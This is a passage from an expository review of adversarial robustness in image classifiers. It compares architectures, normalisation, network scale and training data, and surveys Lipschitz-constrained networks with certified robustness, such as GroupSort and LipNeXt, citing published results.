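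Several early studies reported that transformers were much more robust than convolutional networks. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, objected that these comparisons were unfair. The comparisons typically set ResNet-50, a convolutional network with about 25 million weights, against ViT-B, a transformer with about 86 million. The two models also differed in training data, training length and data augmentation (random alteration of the training images).

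Bai and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer with about 22 million weights. After 100 passes through ImageNet, the two had almost the same clean accuracy, 76.9% and 76.8%. When AutoAttack could change each pixel value by at most 0.001, about a quarter of one step on the 0–255 scale, the transformer kept 22.1% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 17.8%. At the more usual limit of 4/255, both fell to 0%.

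They then trained both networks on adversarial examples from single-step PGD at 4/255. ResNet-50 was much less robust than the transformer until they replaced its ReLU with GELU, the transformer's activation function:

| Network | Activation | Clean accuracy | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.77% | 32.26% | 26.41% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.38% | 40.27% | 35.51% |
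| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.50% | 40.32% | 35.50% |

The transformer's nine-point lead under AutoAttack disappeared with this one change, so it was not evidence that attention resists attack better than convolution.

The training still wasn't identical. The transformer used the AdamW optimiser and strong augmentation, while ResNet-50 used ordinary gradient descent with momentum and no strong augmentation. Bai and colleagues tried exchanging these methods. With ResNet-50's method, the transformer's accuracy under PGD fell to 31.9%. ResNet-50's training collapsed with AdamW and became unstable with strong augmentation. Even the transformer's own method initially gave it only about 4% robust accuracy, because images that had been both augmented and attacked were too hard to learn. Increasing the augmentation gradually over the first ten passes through the training data solved the problem. The tie in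 the table is therefore between two networks trained with different methods, each suited to its network.

The tie also comes from single-step adversarial training, where smooth activation functions had their largest measured benefit. With a stronger training attack, GELU might help ResNet-50 less, and the two designs might no longer match.

Training also explained a difference under another kind of attack, which pastes four textured patches over up to 10% of the image. Without adversarial training, the transformer kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 19.7%. But the transformer's training had included CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, and ResNet-50's had not. Adding CutMix raised ResNet-50 to 49.1%, and adding random image distortions as well raised it to 52.4%. Transformers kept an advantage on images with natural corruptions or unusual textures, which is a separate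 property from resisting an attacker. Bai and colleagues attributed this advantage to attention itself.

A later benchmark, *EasyRobust* (2025), again found adversarially trained transformers more robust than convolutional networks. It left out some very large models to make the comparison fairer, since robustness tends to grow with size. However, the training method can matter a lot even within a single architecture. Under AutoAttack, the benchmark's own ResNet-50 scored 6.32 and 8.66 percentage points higher than two ResNet-50s trained with earlier fast versions of adversarial training. Differences of that size could easily hide an effect of architecture or be mistaken for one.

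There is also a theoretical reason why attention might matter less under adversarial training. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyses a small transformer with one attention layer followed by a fixed linear layer. In the paper's idealised data, one patch of each input carries a signal identifying the class and the others contain noise. The attacker can change every patch by up to τ.

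If τ is small compared with the signal, the attention layer learns to give the signal patch more weight. If τ is moderately large, the attacker's changes cancel the differences between signal and noise that the attention layer would learn from. The attention weights then stay almost equal, so the layer takes a plain average of the patches and the network becomes a linear model. It can still classify robustly, but it needs a stronger signal or more training examples.

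Real transformers can't lose their attention so completely, because the adversarially trained DeiT-S classified two thirds of ImageNet's photographs correctly, which a linear model could not do. The theorem also requires the input dimension to grow at least as fast as the fourth power of the number of training examples, and no image dataset comes close to meeting that condition. The theorem is more useful as a possible reason why adversarial training could narrow the difference between designs than as an account of any particular network.

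### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation is a standard component of convolutional networks. During training, it takes each unit's weighted sum, subtracts the average over the current batch of images, and divides by the standard deviation. It then multiplies the result by one learned number and adds another. This usually makes training faster and less sensitive to its settings.

Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, compared networks with and without it, all with ordinary training. Most were versions of VGG, a plain stack of convolutional layers. For the wide residual network they used Fixup, a way of choosing the initial weights that reduces the need for normalisation. They attacked the networks with 20 steps of ℓ∞ PGD:

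| Data and network | Clean, without batch norm | Clean, with | Attacked, without | Attacked, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN), 8-layer VGG | 92.6% | 94.5% | 27.1% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, 8-layer VGG | 87.9% | 88.7% | 52.9% | 35.7% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 94.6% | 95.9% | 20.3% | 14.9% |
| ImageNet, 16-layer VGG | 90.4% | 91.5% | 32.8% | 22.0% |

The ImageNet figures count an answer as correct if the right class is among the network's top five.

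In tests by Galloway and colleagues, batch normalisation raised clean accuracy by about one or two points and lowered accuracy under attack by 5 to 17 points. Ordinary networks kept some accuracy only because the attacks were mild. The researchers limited perturbations to 0.03 on SVHN and CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on ImageNet, after rescaling the images to a variance of 1. If these limits apply to the rescaled values, 0.03 on CIFAR-10 is only about 2/255 on the original scale. The researchers said the tests were not a formal security evaluation. On ImageNet, transferred adversarial examples gave results consistent with the direct attack, so gradient masking is a less likely explanation for the difference.

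Other design choices mattered as much as batch normalisation. When Galloway and colleagues trained for longer on CIFAR-10, an 8-layer VGG kept 55.6% accuracy without batch normalisation and 40.6% with it, though the normalised network also used a higher learning rate. A 13-layer VGG without batch normalisation kept only 40.3%, so having five more layers was associated with about as large a loss as using batch normalisation. On ImageNet, a ResNet-18 with batch normalisation kept 31.1% and a 13-layer VGG without it kept 29.2%.

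The effect also comes through training. After training, batch normalisation normally uses fixed averages, so it only multiplies each unit's sum by one constant and adds another. Moving those constants into the preceding layer's weights and bias produces a network without batch normalisation that has exactly the same outputs and adversarial examples. A plain VGG can therefore represent every classifier that a batch-normalised VGG can, and removing batch normalisation changes which of them training finds.

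Galloway and colleagues' explanation is that batch normalisation discards information about how far apart inputs are, because it forces every unit to have the same average and spread over each batch. They also cite an earlier theoretical analysis that found batch normalisation makes gradients grow out of control in deep networks.

Galloway and colleagues, who include Tanay, used the same idea to question the finding in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that vulnerability still grew with the square root of the input dimension after ordinary training. They argue that batch normalisation confounded that experiment. When they replaced it with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the relationship disappeared. This fits Tanay and Griffin's earlier linear classifier, which became no easier to fool on larger images. But they removed batch normalisation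 and added the penalty at the same time, so the experiment does not show which change made the difference.

Studies of batch normalisation under adversarial training have reached different conclusions. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2022) found that batch normalisation gave better robustness than three other normalisation methods, which compute their averages over groups of channels, a whole layer or a single channel of one image. That result doesn't show how a network without normalisation would do. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (Wang and colleagues, 2022) reported that a ResNet-50 designed to train without normalisation was more accurate and more robust on ImageNet than a batch-normalised version. The two findings are compatible if batch normalisation is the best of the usual normalisation methods but a network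 designed to train without normalisation is better still.

### Depth and width

*Chaos Theory and Adversarial Robustness* (Kent, 2022) compares a deep network to a chaotic system, in which small initial differences grow with every step. Kent divided the distance an attack moves a network's output by the size of the change to the input, using root-mean-square distances for both. In untrained convolutional networks with 32 channels, given random noise as input, this ratio rose from 0.75 with 2 layers to 109 with 32 layers. In trained ResNets, it hardly depended on depth, at 781 for 18 layers and 847 for 152. The residual connections seem to prevent most of the growth with depth.

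The result for untrained networks does not necessarily contradict the proof that the gradient's typical size at initialisation does not depend on depth, because that proof assumes no normalisation and every layer of Kent's plain networks included batch normalisation. The growth may therefore come from batch normalisation rather than from depth alone, as the theoretical analysis that Galloway and colleagues cite would predict. Galloway and colleagues found that, without batch normalisation, deeper fully connected networks were more robust on MNIST but deeper VGGs were less robust on CIFAR-10. Kent's ratio also has a drawback as a measure of vulnerability, because multiplying all the logits by ten makes the ratio ten times larger without changing any decision.

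Under adversarial training, larger networks usually do better. Gowal and colleagues varied the size of wide residual networks on CIFAR-10. In a name such as WRN-28-10, the first number is the number of layers and the second is a multiplier on the number of channels in each. Going from WRN-28-10 to WRN-46-20 raised robust accuracy from 50.80% to 53.24%. Adding depth helped more than adding width. WRN-46-15 and WRN-28-20 took about the same time to train, but the deeper network reached 52.74% and the wider one 51.78%. That gap of about one point is four times the spread they measured between repeated runs.

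Huang and colleagues studied depth and width in more detail. A residual network for CIFAR-10 has three stages, each working at a lower resolution than the one before. They trained 343 networks with different combinations of stage depths and 512 with different combinations of stage widths. Adding layers or channels did not reliably improve robustness, and networks with similar computation differed widely in robustness. The most robust ones had fewer layers and channels in the last stage.

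They turned these findings into a rule for dividing a fixed amount of computation between depth and width. Total depth is the number of blocks in the three stages, where a block is a short group of layers with a residual connection around it, and total width is the sum of the stages' width multipliers. Robustness was highest when total depth was about 70% of the sum of the two. WRN-28-10 has 4 blocks and a multiplier of 10 in every stage, so its totals are 12 and 30, and depth is only 29% of the sum. A network that follows the rule with about the same computation has 14, 14 and 7 blocks with multipliers of 5, 7 and 3, so its totals are 35 and 15.

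### The design of a block

The blocks themselves can also vary. Huang and colleagues improved theirs in four steps, keeping the amount of computation almost constant. They measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a 40-step attack based on Carlini and Wagner's:

| Block | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Basic block, as in wide residual networks | 54.52% |
| Bottleneck, which reduces the number of channels before the main convolution and restores it afterwards | 55.07% |
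| With the convolution split into parallel groups | 55.53% |
| With each group also receiving the previous group's output | 56.94% |
| With a learned multiplier for each channel and an extra skip connection | 57.78% |

All of these networks apply the activation function before each convolution. Placing it after the convolution, which is more common, made the basic block substantially less robust.

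Most of these changes came from networks designed for clean accuracy, but the channel multipliers, known as squeeze-and-excitation, needed adjusting. They usually improve ordinary networks, but under adversarial training the standard version lowered both clean and robust accuracy. Huang and colleagues suspected that it amplified or suppressed some channels too much. It improved robustness when given an extra connection that carries the original values around the multiplier.

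The RobustResNet family combines the new blocks with the new proportions. The next table compares it with ordinary wide residual networks after the same adversarial training, using AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Computation is in billions of arithmetic operations per image.

| Wide residual network | Computation, old and new | Robust accuracy, old | Robust accuracy, new | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
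| WRN-28-10 | 5.2 and 5.1 | 51.66% | 54.42% | 2.8 points |
| WRN-34-12 | 9.6 and 10.8 | 51.97% | 55.49% | 3.5 points |
| WRN-46-14 | 18.6 and 19.9 | 52.63% | 55.84% | 3.2 points |
| WRN-70-16 | 38.8 and 39.4 | 52.80% | 56.29% | 3.5 points |

These are averages over three runs, and Huang and colleagues report spreads of 0.3 points or less for the older networks, so chance cannot explain the gains. The smallest new network beats the largest old one, which needs more than seven times as much computation. Making the old design that much larger added only 1.1 points.

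This is the clearest evidence that architecture affects how vulnerable a network is when training and computation stay the same, but the effect is limited. After more than 1,200 trained networks, the best design still failed on almost 44% of the test images.

### Architecture compared with data and computation

The new design's advantage shrank when training improved, which suggests that better training and better design fix some of the same mistakes. With longer training, weights averaged over time and CutMix, WRN-28-10 rose from 51.66% to 57.50%, a larger gain than the redesign had given. The smallest RobustResNet reached 59.39% with similar training, so its lead fell from 2.8 points to 1.9, while the largest one's lead fell from 3.5 to 1.0. When training also included 500,000 extra images, the smallest RobustResNet reached 63.70%, against 62.80% for the best WRN-28-10 in Huang and colleagues'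 comparison.

Gowal and colleagues found that adding 500,000 extra images raised the robust accuracy of WRN-28-10 by 7.6 points, about three times the gain from their largest increase in network size. The extra images had to resemble the original ones. With another selection of extra images, robust accuracy was 57.29% with 200,000, 59.12% with 500,000 and 58.89% with a million, probably because the last images added were less relevant to the ten classes. They reached 65.88% under AutoAttack by combining extra data, a much larger network and several training improvements.

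Making the network larger helped slightly more when there was more training data. Moving from WRN-28-10 to WRN-46-20 added 2.4 points without the extra images and 2.7 with them. But the benefit of size seems to level off. Lee and Chung counted the CIFAR-10 training images that every network of a given design failed to learn robustly. The count fell by two thirds between ResNet-18 and WRN-28-10, but only from 1,697 to 1,559 between WRN-28-10 and the deeper WRN-34-10.

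Two studies estimate how far more computation could improve robustness. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti et al., 2023) fits scaling laws, formulas that predict a network's performance from the resources spent on it, and finds that extra computation improves adversarial training less than it improves ordinary training. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson et al., 2024) also accounts for training-set size and the quality of synthetic images. Earlier record-holding networks had divided their computation inefficiently between these, and a better division produced a network with about 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The study's formulas predict that robust accuracy will keep rising slowly and level off near 90%.

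The history of RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, also suggests that training and scale have mattered more than new kinds of architecture. In December 2022, the smallest RobustResNet, with 19 million weights, ranked seventh for CIFAR-10. The six networks above it were all wide residual networks, each with at least about 250 million more weights. The 74% network from 2024, which was trained mostly on synthetic images, is also a wide residual network. So is the hardened network of Mądry and colleagues, which has 44% accuracy under AutoAttack. Most of the 30-point improvement from that network to the 2024 one therefore came from better training, more data and larger networks within the same family.

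Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the altered images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that human accuracy would level off near 90%, about the same as the predicted ceiling for networks. The attack had changed some of these small pictures so much that they no longer clearly showed their original class. Robust accuracy counts a different answer on such a picture as a mistake, even though it may not be one, so the predicted ceiling does not mean that networks must always remain vulnerable on a tenth of the images. The human study was small, and the ceiling for networks is an extrapolation far beyond any network yet trained. If both estimates are roughly right, about 16 of the 26 points that the best network lost were real failures that people would have avoided.

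## Networks built to limit how far their output can move

Testing a network with attacks can only give an upper bound on its robust accuracy. Some researchers have built networks that limit how far the output can move for a given change in the input. They can use this limit to prove, for each image, that no change within a certain distance alters the network's answer. The proof covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, and gradient masking cannot inflate the result. These networks are therefore the strongest case for fixing adversarial vulnerability through architecture.

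### From a limit to a guarantee

These networks limit their Lipschitz constant. If every layer has a constant of 1, two inputs that are 0.5 apart in ℓ2 distance produce outputs at most 0.5 apart at every layer, including the logits.

A network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. This bound is useless for an ordinary network, since 50 layers with a constant of 2 give a product of about 10¹⁵. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on ten years of this work, that the product is usually far larger than the true constant. If every layer has a constant of 1, the product is 1 at any depth.

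Suppose that such a network's highest logit exceeds the next one by m. If an attacker moves the image by an ℓ2 distance r, the vector of logits also moves by at most r. The attacker can shrink the gap most by lowering the top logit and raising the runner-up by r/√2 each, which moves the vector by the full √(r²/2 + r²/2) = r. This shrinks the gap by 2r/√2 = √2 · r, so the predicted class cannot change as long as r is less than m/√2.

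A gap of 0.8 guarantees that the answer stays the same within a radius of 0.8/√2, or about 0.57, when pixel values run from 0 to 1. The radius researchers most often report for these networks is 36/255, or about 0.14, which requires a gap of only 0.2.

The correct class's lead over the runner-up is a poor measure of robustness unless the network's Lipschitz constant is also known. Brau and colleagues plotted the outputs of an ordinary ResNet-56 and a network with a constant of 1 around one CIFAR-10 image. The ResNet gave the correct class a lead of 10.2, but that lead vanished within a distance of about 0.07 from the image. The other network's lead was only 0.34, yet its answer was guaranteed not to change within a distance of 0.24.

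Computing this guarantee takes one run of the network. The main alternatives take more computation. Formal verification uses a solver to search for a counterexample. Doing this exactly is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so it quickly becomes impractical as the networks grow. Randomised smoothing classifies thousands of noisy copies of an image and takes a vote, and its guarantee holds only with high probability. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) built Lipschitz networks that assign a class to every pixel of a street scene, and found them about 600 times faster than randomised smoothing, with comparable guarantees.

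The guarantee means that the answer is stable, but the answer may still be wrong. The guarantee is also conservative, because an image that misses the required gap may still have no adversarial example nearby. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on true robust accuracy.

### Keeping the weights from stretching or shrinking

A layer of weighted sums multiplies its input by a matrix, and the layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which that matrix can stretch a vector. Dividing the matrix by this factor makes the constant 1. However, the matrix may then shrink vectors in other directions, and the shrinkage accumulates across layers. A signal that loses 10% of its length in each of 20 layers ends up at 12% of its original length. The logits then change so little with the input that the gaps between them, and hence the guaranteed radii, are small.

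Orthogonal matrices avoid this because they only rotate or reflect vectors and leave every length unchanged. The difficulty is keeping a matrix orthogonal while training changes it. Brau and colleagues describe three approaches:

- Parseval networks, from 2017, add a penalty to the loss that pulls the weights towards orthogonality. The weights only come close, so the bound is not strict.
- Most later designs compute the weights from unrestricted numbers with a formula that never gives a stretching matrix. In two dimensions, for example, the matrix with rows (cos θ, −sin θ) and (sin θ, cos θ) is a rotation for every θ, so training can change θ freely.
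- The newest designs change the training algorithm so that each update turns one orthogonal matrix into another.

Standard attention does not fit this scheme because its weights depend on the input, so its sensitivity has no upper limit over all possible inputs. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with robustness guarantees at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Why ReLU wastes the allowance

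ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1, since max(0, x) never changes by more than x does. A network that combines it with orthogonal weights therefore still limits how far its output can move, but becomes much less expressive. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, traced this lost expressiveness to gradients shrinking during backpropagation. For example, if the gradient arriving at two ReLU units is (0.6, 0.8), its length is 1. If the second unit is off, the gradient becomes (0.6, 0), and its length falls to 0.6. An ordinary network can compensate with larger weights elsewhere, but no layer in this network can amplify the gradient.

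The absolute value function shows the effect. An ordinary network computes |x| as max(0, x) + max(0, −x), using weights of 1 and −1 in the first layer and 1 and 1 in the second. Each pair has length √2, so each layer can stretch its input by that factor. Dividing both pairs by √2 brings each layer within the limit, but the network then computes |x|/2. Its output is half as steep as the limit allows, which would halve every gap.

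Anil and colleagues studied networks whose weight matrices never stretch a vector, and whose activation function acts on each unit separately, never decreases, and never changes by more than its input does. They proved that if such a network's gradient has length 1 almost everywhere, the network must be linear. Sigmoid and tanh therefore have the same weakness as ReLU.

On MNIST, Anil and colleagues trained a ReLU network with its Lipschitz constant limited to 10, but it reached only about 8. As they tightened the limit, more units stayed on for most images, and up to about 10% were on for every training image. A ReLU unit that is always on computes only a weighted sum, so the network kept its gradient from shrinking by becoming less nonlinear.

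### Sorting and folding

Anil and colleagues replaced ReLU with GroupSort, which divides a layer's values into groups and sorts each group. With groups of two it is called MaxMin:

MaxMin(x, y) = (max(x, y), min(x, y))

GroupSort sorts the values within each group, so the pair (1.2, 3.0) becomes (3.0, 1.2). Sorting only rearranges values, so it preserves the gradient's length, but it is still nonlinear because the order depends on the input. Unlike the output of k-winners-take-all, GroupSort's output never jumps suddenly, because two values are equal at the moment they swap places.

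A network with MaxMin can compute |x| within the limit. The first layer produces (x/√2, −x/√2), which MaxMin sorts into (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2). Output weights of 1/√2 and −1/√2 then give |x|. Both pairs of weights have length 1.

A newer function, β-Abs, takes the absolute value of a fraction β of a layer's values and leaves the rest unchanged. Its slope is always 1 or −1, so it also preserves the gradient's length. With β = 0.5, a network using it can compute any function that a MaxMin network can. MaxMin sorts pairs of values, which keeps each pair's sum and replaces the difference with its absolute value, so it is equivalent to rotating the values, taking the absolute value of half of them, and rotating back. The neighbouring orthogonal weights can include both rotations.

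ReLU can still suit designs that subtract a layer's output from its input. In one dimension, such a layer can compute x − 2 · max(0, x), which equals −|x| and has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at 0. According to Brau and colleagues, *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves that residual networks like these can use ReLU to approximate any single-output function with a Lipschitz constant of 1. The weakness thus comes from combining ReLU with plain layers.

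### How much the activation function matters

Anil and colleagues measured how well different activation functions use the allowance. They trained small networks with a constant of at most 1 to give high scores to one set of images and low scores to another. One set held real images and the other held images from a generator network. The result is the difference between the two average scores, so a higher number means that the network separated the sets more widely:

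| Activation | MNIST, weights scaled down | MNIST, orthogonal weights | CIFAR-10, weights scaled down | CIFAR-10, orthogonal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.95 | 1.40 | 1.12 | 1.39 |
| MaxMin | 1.36 | 2.16 | 1.62 | 2.08 |
| GroupSort, groups of 4 | 1.64 | 2.31 | 1.63 | 2.17 |

With orthogonal weights, MaxMin produced about 50% more separation than ReLU. Using orthogonal weights gave a similar gain in most cases, so the full benefit requires both MaxMin and orthogonal weights.

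The figures are score differences, not certified accuracies, but tests of robustness support the same conclusion. On MNIST, Anil and colleagues found that MaxMin networks had higher clean accuracy and larger score gaps than ReLU networks when the limit applied to the ℓ∞ norm. In *Universal Lipschitz Approximation in Bounded Depth Neural Networks* (2019), which compared shallow networks trained with a penalty on the Lipschitz constant, GroupSort gave much better guarantees than ReLU in both norms tested.

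Once an activation function preserves the gradient's length, improving it further has mattered little. In *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations*, Prach and Lampert (2023) proved that MaxMin networks still cannot represent some simple functions under an ℓ2 limit. Their example is a zigzag line that rises with slope 1, falls with slope −1 between −½ and ½, then rises with slope 1 again. Its values at −100 and 100 are −99 and 99, so it keeps 99% of the distance between those points. The share approaches 100% for points further out.

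A MaxMin network cannot represent every one-dimensional function that has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and consists of finitely many straight segments. This is because it bends a line by folding it, as the absolute value does. Points equally far on either side of the fold move closer together by a fixed percentage, however far apart they are, and later layers cannot restore the distance. Prach and Lampert therefore designed the N-activation, a zigzag with two adjustable corners, and proved that networks using it can represent all of these functions.

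The extra expressive power barely changed the results on photographs. In nine comparisons across three datasets and three layer types, switching from MaxMin to the N-activation changed certified accuracy at 36/255 by between −0.6 and +0.9 percentage points. Prach and Lampert concluded that expressiveness might matter little in practice and that these networks may have other fundamental restrictions.

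Differences between activation functions were equally small in the β-Abs experiments. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at 36/255 was 72.7% with MaxMin, 72.9% with β = 0.5, 73.2% with β = 0.75 and 72.5% with β = 1. MaxMin and β = 0.5 can represent the same networks, so the 0.2 points between them must come from training or chance. The other differences are therefore weak evidence that one activation function is better than another.

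### LipNeXt

β-Abs comes from Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, who set out to make these networks much larger. Earlier designs spent a lot of computation on keeping convolutions within the limit, so LipNeXt has none. Each of its blocks works in five steps:

1. Add a learned number to each position, so that the network can tell positions apart.
2. Mix the channels at each position with an orthogonal matrix.
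3. Shift a sixteenth of the channels by one pixel in each of the four directions, wrapping around at the edges, then undo the mixing.
4. Apply a second orthogonal matrix and add a bias.
5. Apply β-Abs with β = 0.75.

The shift brings in information from neighbouring pixels, as a convolution would, but preserves lengths because it only moves values around. Removing it lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 from 73.2% to 53.6%, and shifting every channel lowered it to 67.4%.

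During training, each update multiplies a weight matrix by a small rotation. Because the rotation is small, the first few terms of a series approximate it well, and computing them takes a few matrix multiplications. Tiny errors build up, so the algorithm replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the data.

Hu and colleagues compared LipNeXt on CIFAR-10 with designs from the previous five years. None of these networks trained on generated images:

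| Design | Weights | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley (2021) | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| CPL (2022) | 236 million | 78.5% | 64.4% | 48.0% | 33.0% |
| AOL (2022) | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| SLL (2023) | 236 million | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| LiResNet (2024) | 83 million | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
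| BRONet (2025) | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |

Certified accuracy at 36/255 rose by almost 12 points between 2021 and 2026. The latest gain, from BRONet to LipNeXt, was only 0.6 points at that radius for networks of similar size, but 3.4 points at 108/255. A larger LipNeXt trained with generated images reached 92.7% clean accuracy and 81.7% certified accuracy at 36/255.

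ImageNet had long been the main weakness of this approach. The table shows results for networks trained with the smaller radius in mind:

| Design | Weights | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0% | 41.2% |

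LipNeXt beat the best earlier result by half a percentage point. It used more than 20 times as many weights as the earlier network, but it was trained without generated images. The improvement was much larger at a radius of 1, where LipNeXt certified 22.4% of the images and LiResNet certified 14.2%.

### What the guarantees cost and leave out

The clearest drawback of these networks is lower accuracy on unaltered images. The ordinary ResNet-50 in Bai and colleagues' experiments classified 76.9% of ImageNet's test images correctly with about 25 million weights. LipNeXt is 80 times as large and about 20 percentage points less accurate. On CIFAR-10, the best LipNeXt comes within about two points of the ordinary network that Salvatore and colleagues tested, but it needs generated images and 512 million weights.

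The radii are also small. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 36/255 can change one pixel value by 36 steps, or 1,296 values by one step each. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, the budget is about 0.65 of a step per value. The usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows ℓ2 changes of up to 1.74, about 12 times as large. Certified accuracy falls quickly as the radius grows. Prach and Lampert's CIFAR-10 networks had 61% to 63% at 36/255 but 4% to 5% at a radius of 1.

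A guarantee in one norm gives only a weak guarantee in another. If a network's prediction for a CIFAR-10 image is guaranteed not to change within an ℓ2 distance of 108/255, the prediction is guaranteed to withstand ℓ∞ changes of only about 2/255.

Guarantees for larger ℓ∞ changes need a different architecture. In an ℓ∞-distance network, each unit returns the largest difference between its inputs and its weights, much as de Alfaro's units did. An ℓ∞ change of ε in the input therefore moves the output by at most ε. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) reports that these networks substantially outperform MaxMin networks on certified ℓ∞ robustness. It also proves that MaxMin networks cannot approximate every function that obeys this limit unless their depth grows at least in proportion to the input dimension.

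Finally, the proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. If rounding let each of 32 layers stretch its input by 1%, the network's constant would be 1.37 and the true radii would be 27% smaller than claimed. Some programs also estimate a layer's constant with a method that approaches the true value from below, so stopping the method early makes the guaranteed radius too large.

Better attacks cannot invalidate a certified figure, but errors in the software can. Brau and colleagues describe a case in which researchers exploited flaws in a published certifier. It certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples were common within that distance. They also point out that LipNeXt uses low-precision arithmetic to save computation, so its guarantees depend on the accuracy of the whole calculation.

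### Where the lost accuracy goes

Limiting a whole network's Lipschitz constant does not have to reduce its clean accuracy. Dividing all the logits of an ordinary ReLU network by its Lipschitz constant gives a network with a constant of 1 that classifies every input the same way, though its guaranteed radii would be tiny. Accuracy can fall when the network must also produce large gaps between logits, and when every layer must meet the limit.

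The second requirement makes the training data harder to fit. Prach and Lampert observe that fitting the training set is generally a bigger problem for these networks than generalising from it. They also cite a proof that, for some data, a network with a constant of 1 needs a much more complicated function to match a simple robust classifier.

If the problem is that these networks fit their training data poorly, larger ones should do better, and on ImageNet they do. Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt on 400 of the 1,000 classes. Quadrupling the number of channels raised clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy at a radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding layers helped less, with almost no gain beyond 64.

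On CIFAR-10, by contrast, the amount of data limited certified accuracy. The larger LipNeXt in the table scored lower than the smaller one at 108/255, and an even larger version scored lower again, which Hu and colleagues attribute to robust overfitting. Adding generated images to the training data raised the 256-million-weight network's certified accuracy from 73.2% to 79.2% at 36/255 and from 43.3% to 54.9% at 108/255. Seven older layer designs trained with such images all scored between 76.4% and 78.3% at 36/255, so the extra data made more difference than the choice among these designs. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement by Prach and Lampert in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy.

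The loss function determines how large the gaps become. Ordinary cross-entropy has no target gap. With two classes, a gap of 0.2 gives the correct class a probability of 0.55, and a gap of 0.8 gives it 0.69. Training pushes on each image in proportion to one minus that probability, so it pushes an image with a gap of 0.2 only about one and a half times as hard as an image with a gap of 0.8.

Prach and Lampert used a modified loss that subtracts an offset of 0.4 from the correct logit, then divides the logits by a temperature of 0.25. The two probabilities become 0.31 and 0.83, so training now pushes the first image about four times as hard as the second. Training therefore focuses mostly on images that are misclassified or barely certified. A higher temperature spreads training more evenly across images, so it keeps widening gaps that are already large. According to Brau and colleagues, raising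 the temperature improves certified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy.

This can make a difference in training look like a difference in architecture. In Hu and colleagues' comparison, AOL leads CPL by 16 points at 108/255, although its clean accuracy is 7 points lower. AOL's inventors had introduced the temperature to do well at large radii. When Prach and Lampert put each type of layer into the same network with MaxMin and used the same loss, AOL scored 34.1% at 108/255 and CPL 35.2%. The original networks also differed in size and layout, so the loss may not explain the whole 16 points, but the AOL layer gave no advantage in the matched comparison.

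LipNeXt's ImageNet results show the same trade-off within one architecture. Hu and colleagues' two-billion-weight network reached 57.0% clean accuracy when trained for a radius of 36/255 and 41.0% when trained for a radius of 1. Both versions have the same layers and the same limit on how far their output can move, so the 16-point difference comes from training for larger gaps.

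## Evidence that the cause lies in the data or the learned features

Adversarial examples often transfer between networks of different designs. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues made adversarial examples against a ResNet-50 and tested them on networks of five architectures. The examples fooled all five to some extent. In the 2014 test on handwritten digits, even a linear classifier often made the same mistake as a deep network.

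If the vulnerability came from a part that only ResNets have, we would not expect a change computed on a ResNet to fool a network without that part. Transfer is therefore evidence against a cause peculiar to one design, but it does not rule out a cause that the designs share. Nearly all image networks compute weighted sums, pass them through simple activation functions and learn by gradient descent, and researchers usually train them on the same few datasets. Any of these could explain why different networks make the same mistakes.

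A shared architecture is not enough for adversarial examples to transfer between networks either. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to resist such examples, and those made on an ordinarily trained network with the same architecture rarely fooled it.

### A power law that many models share

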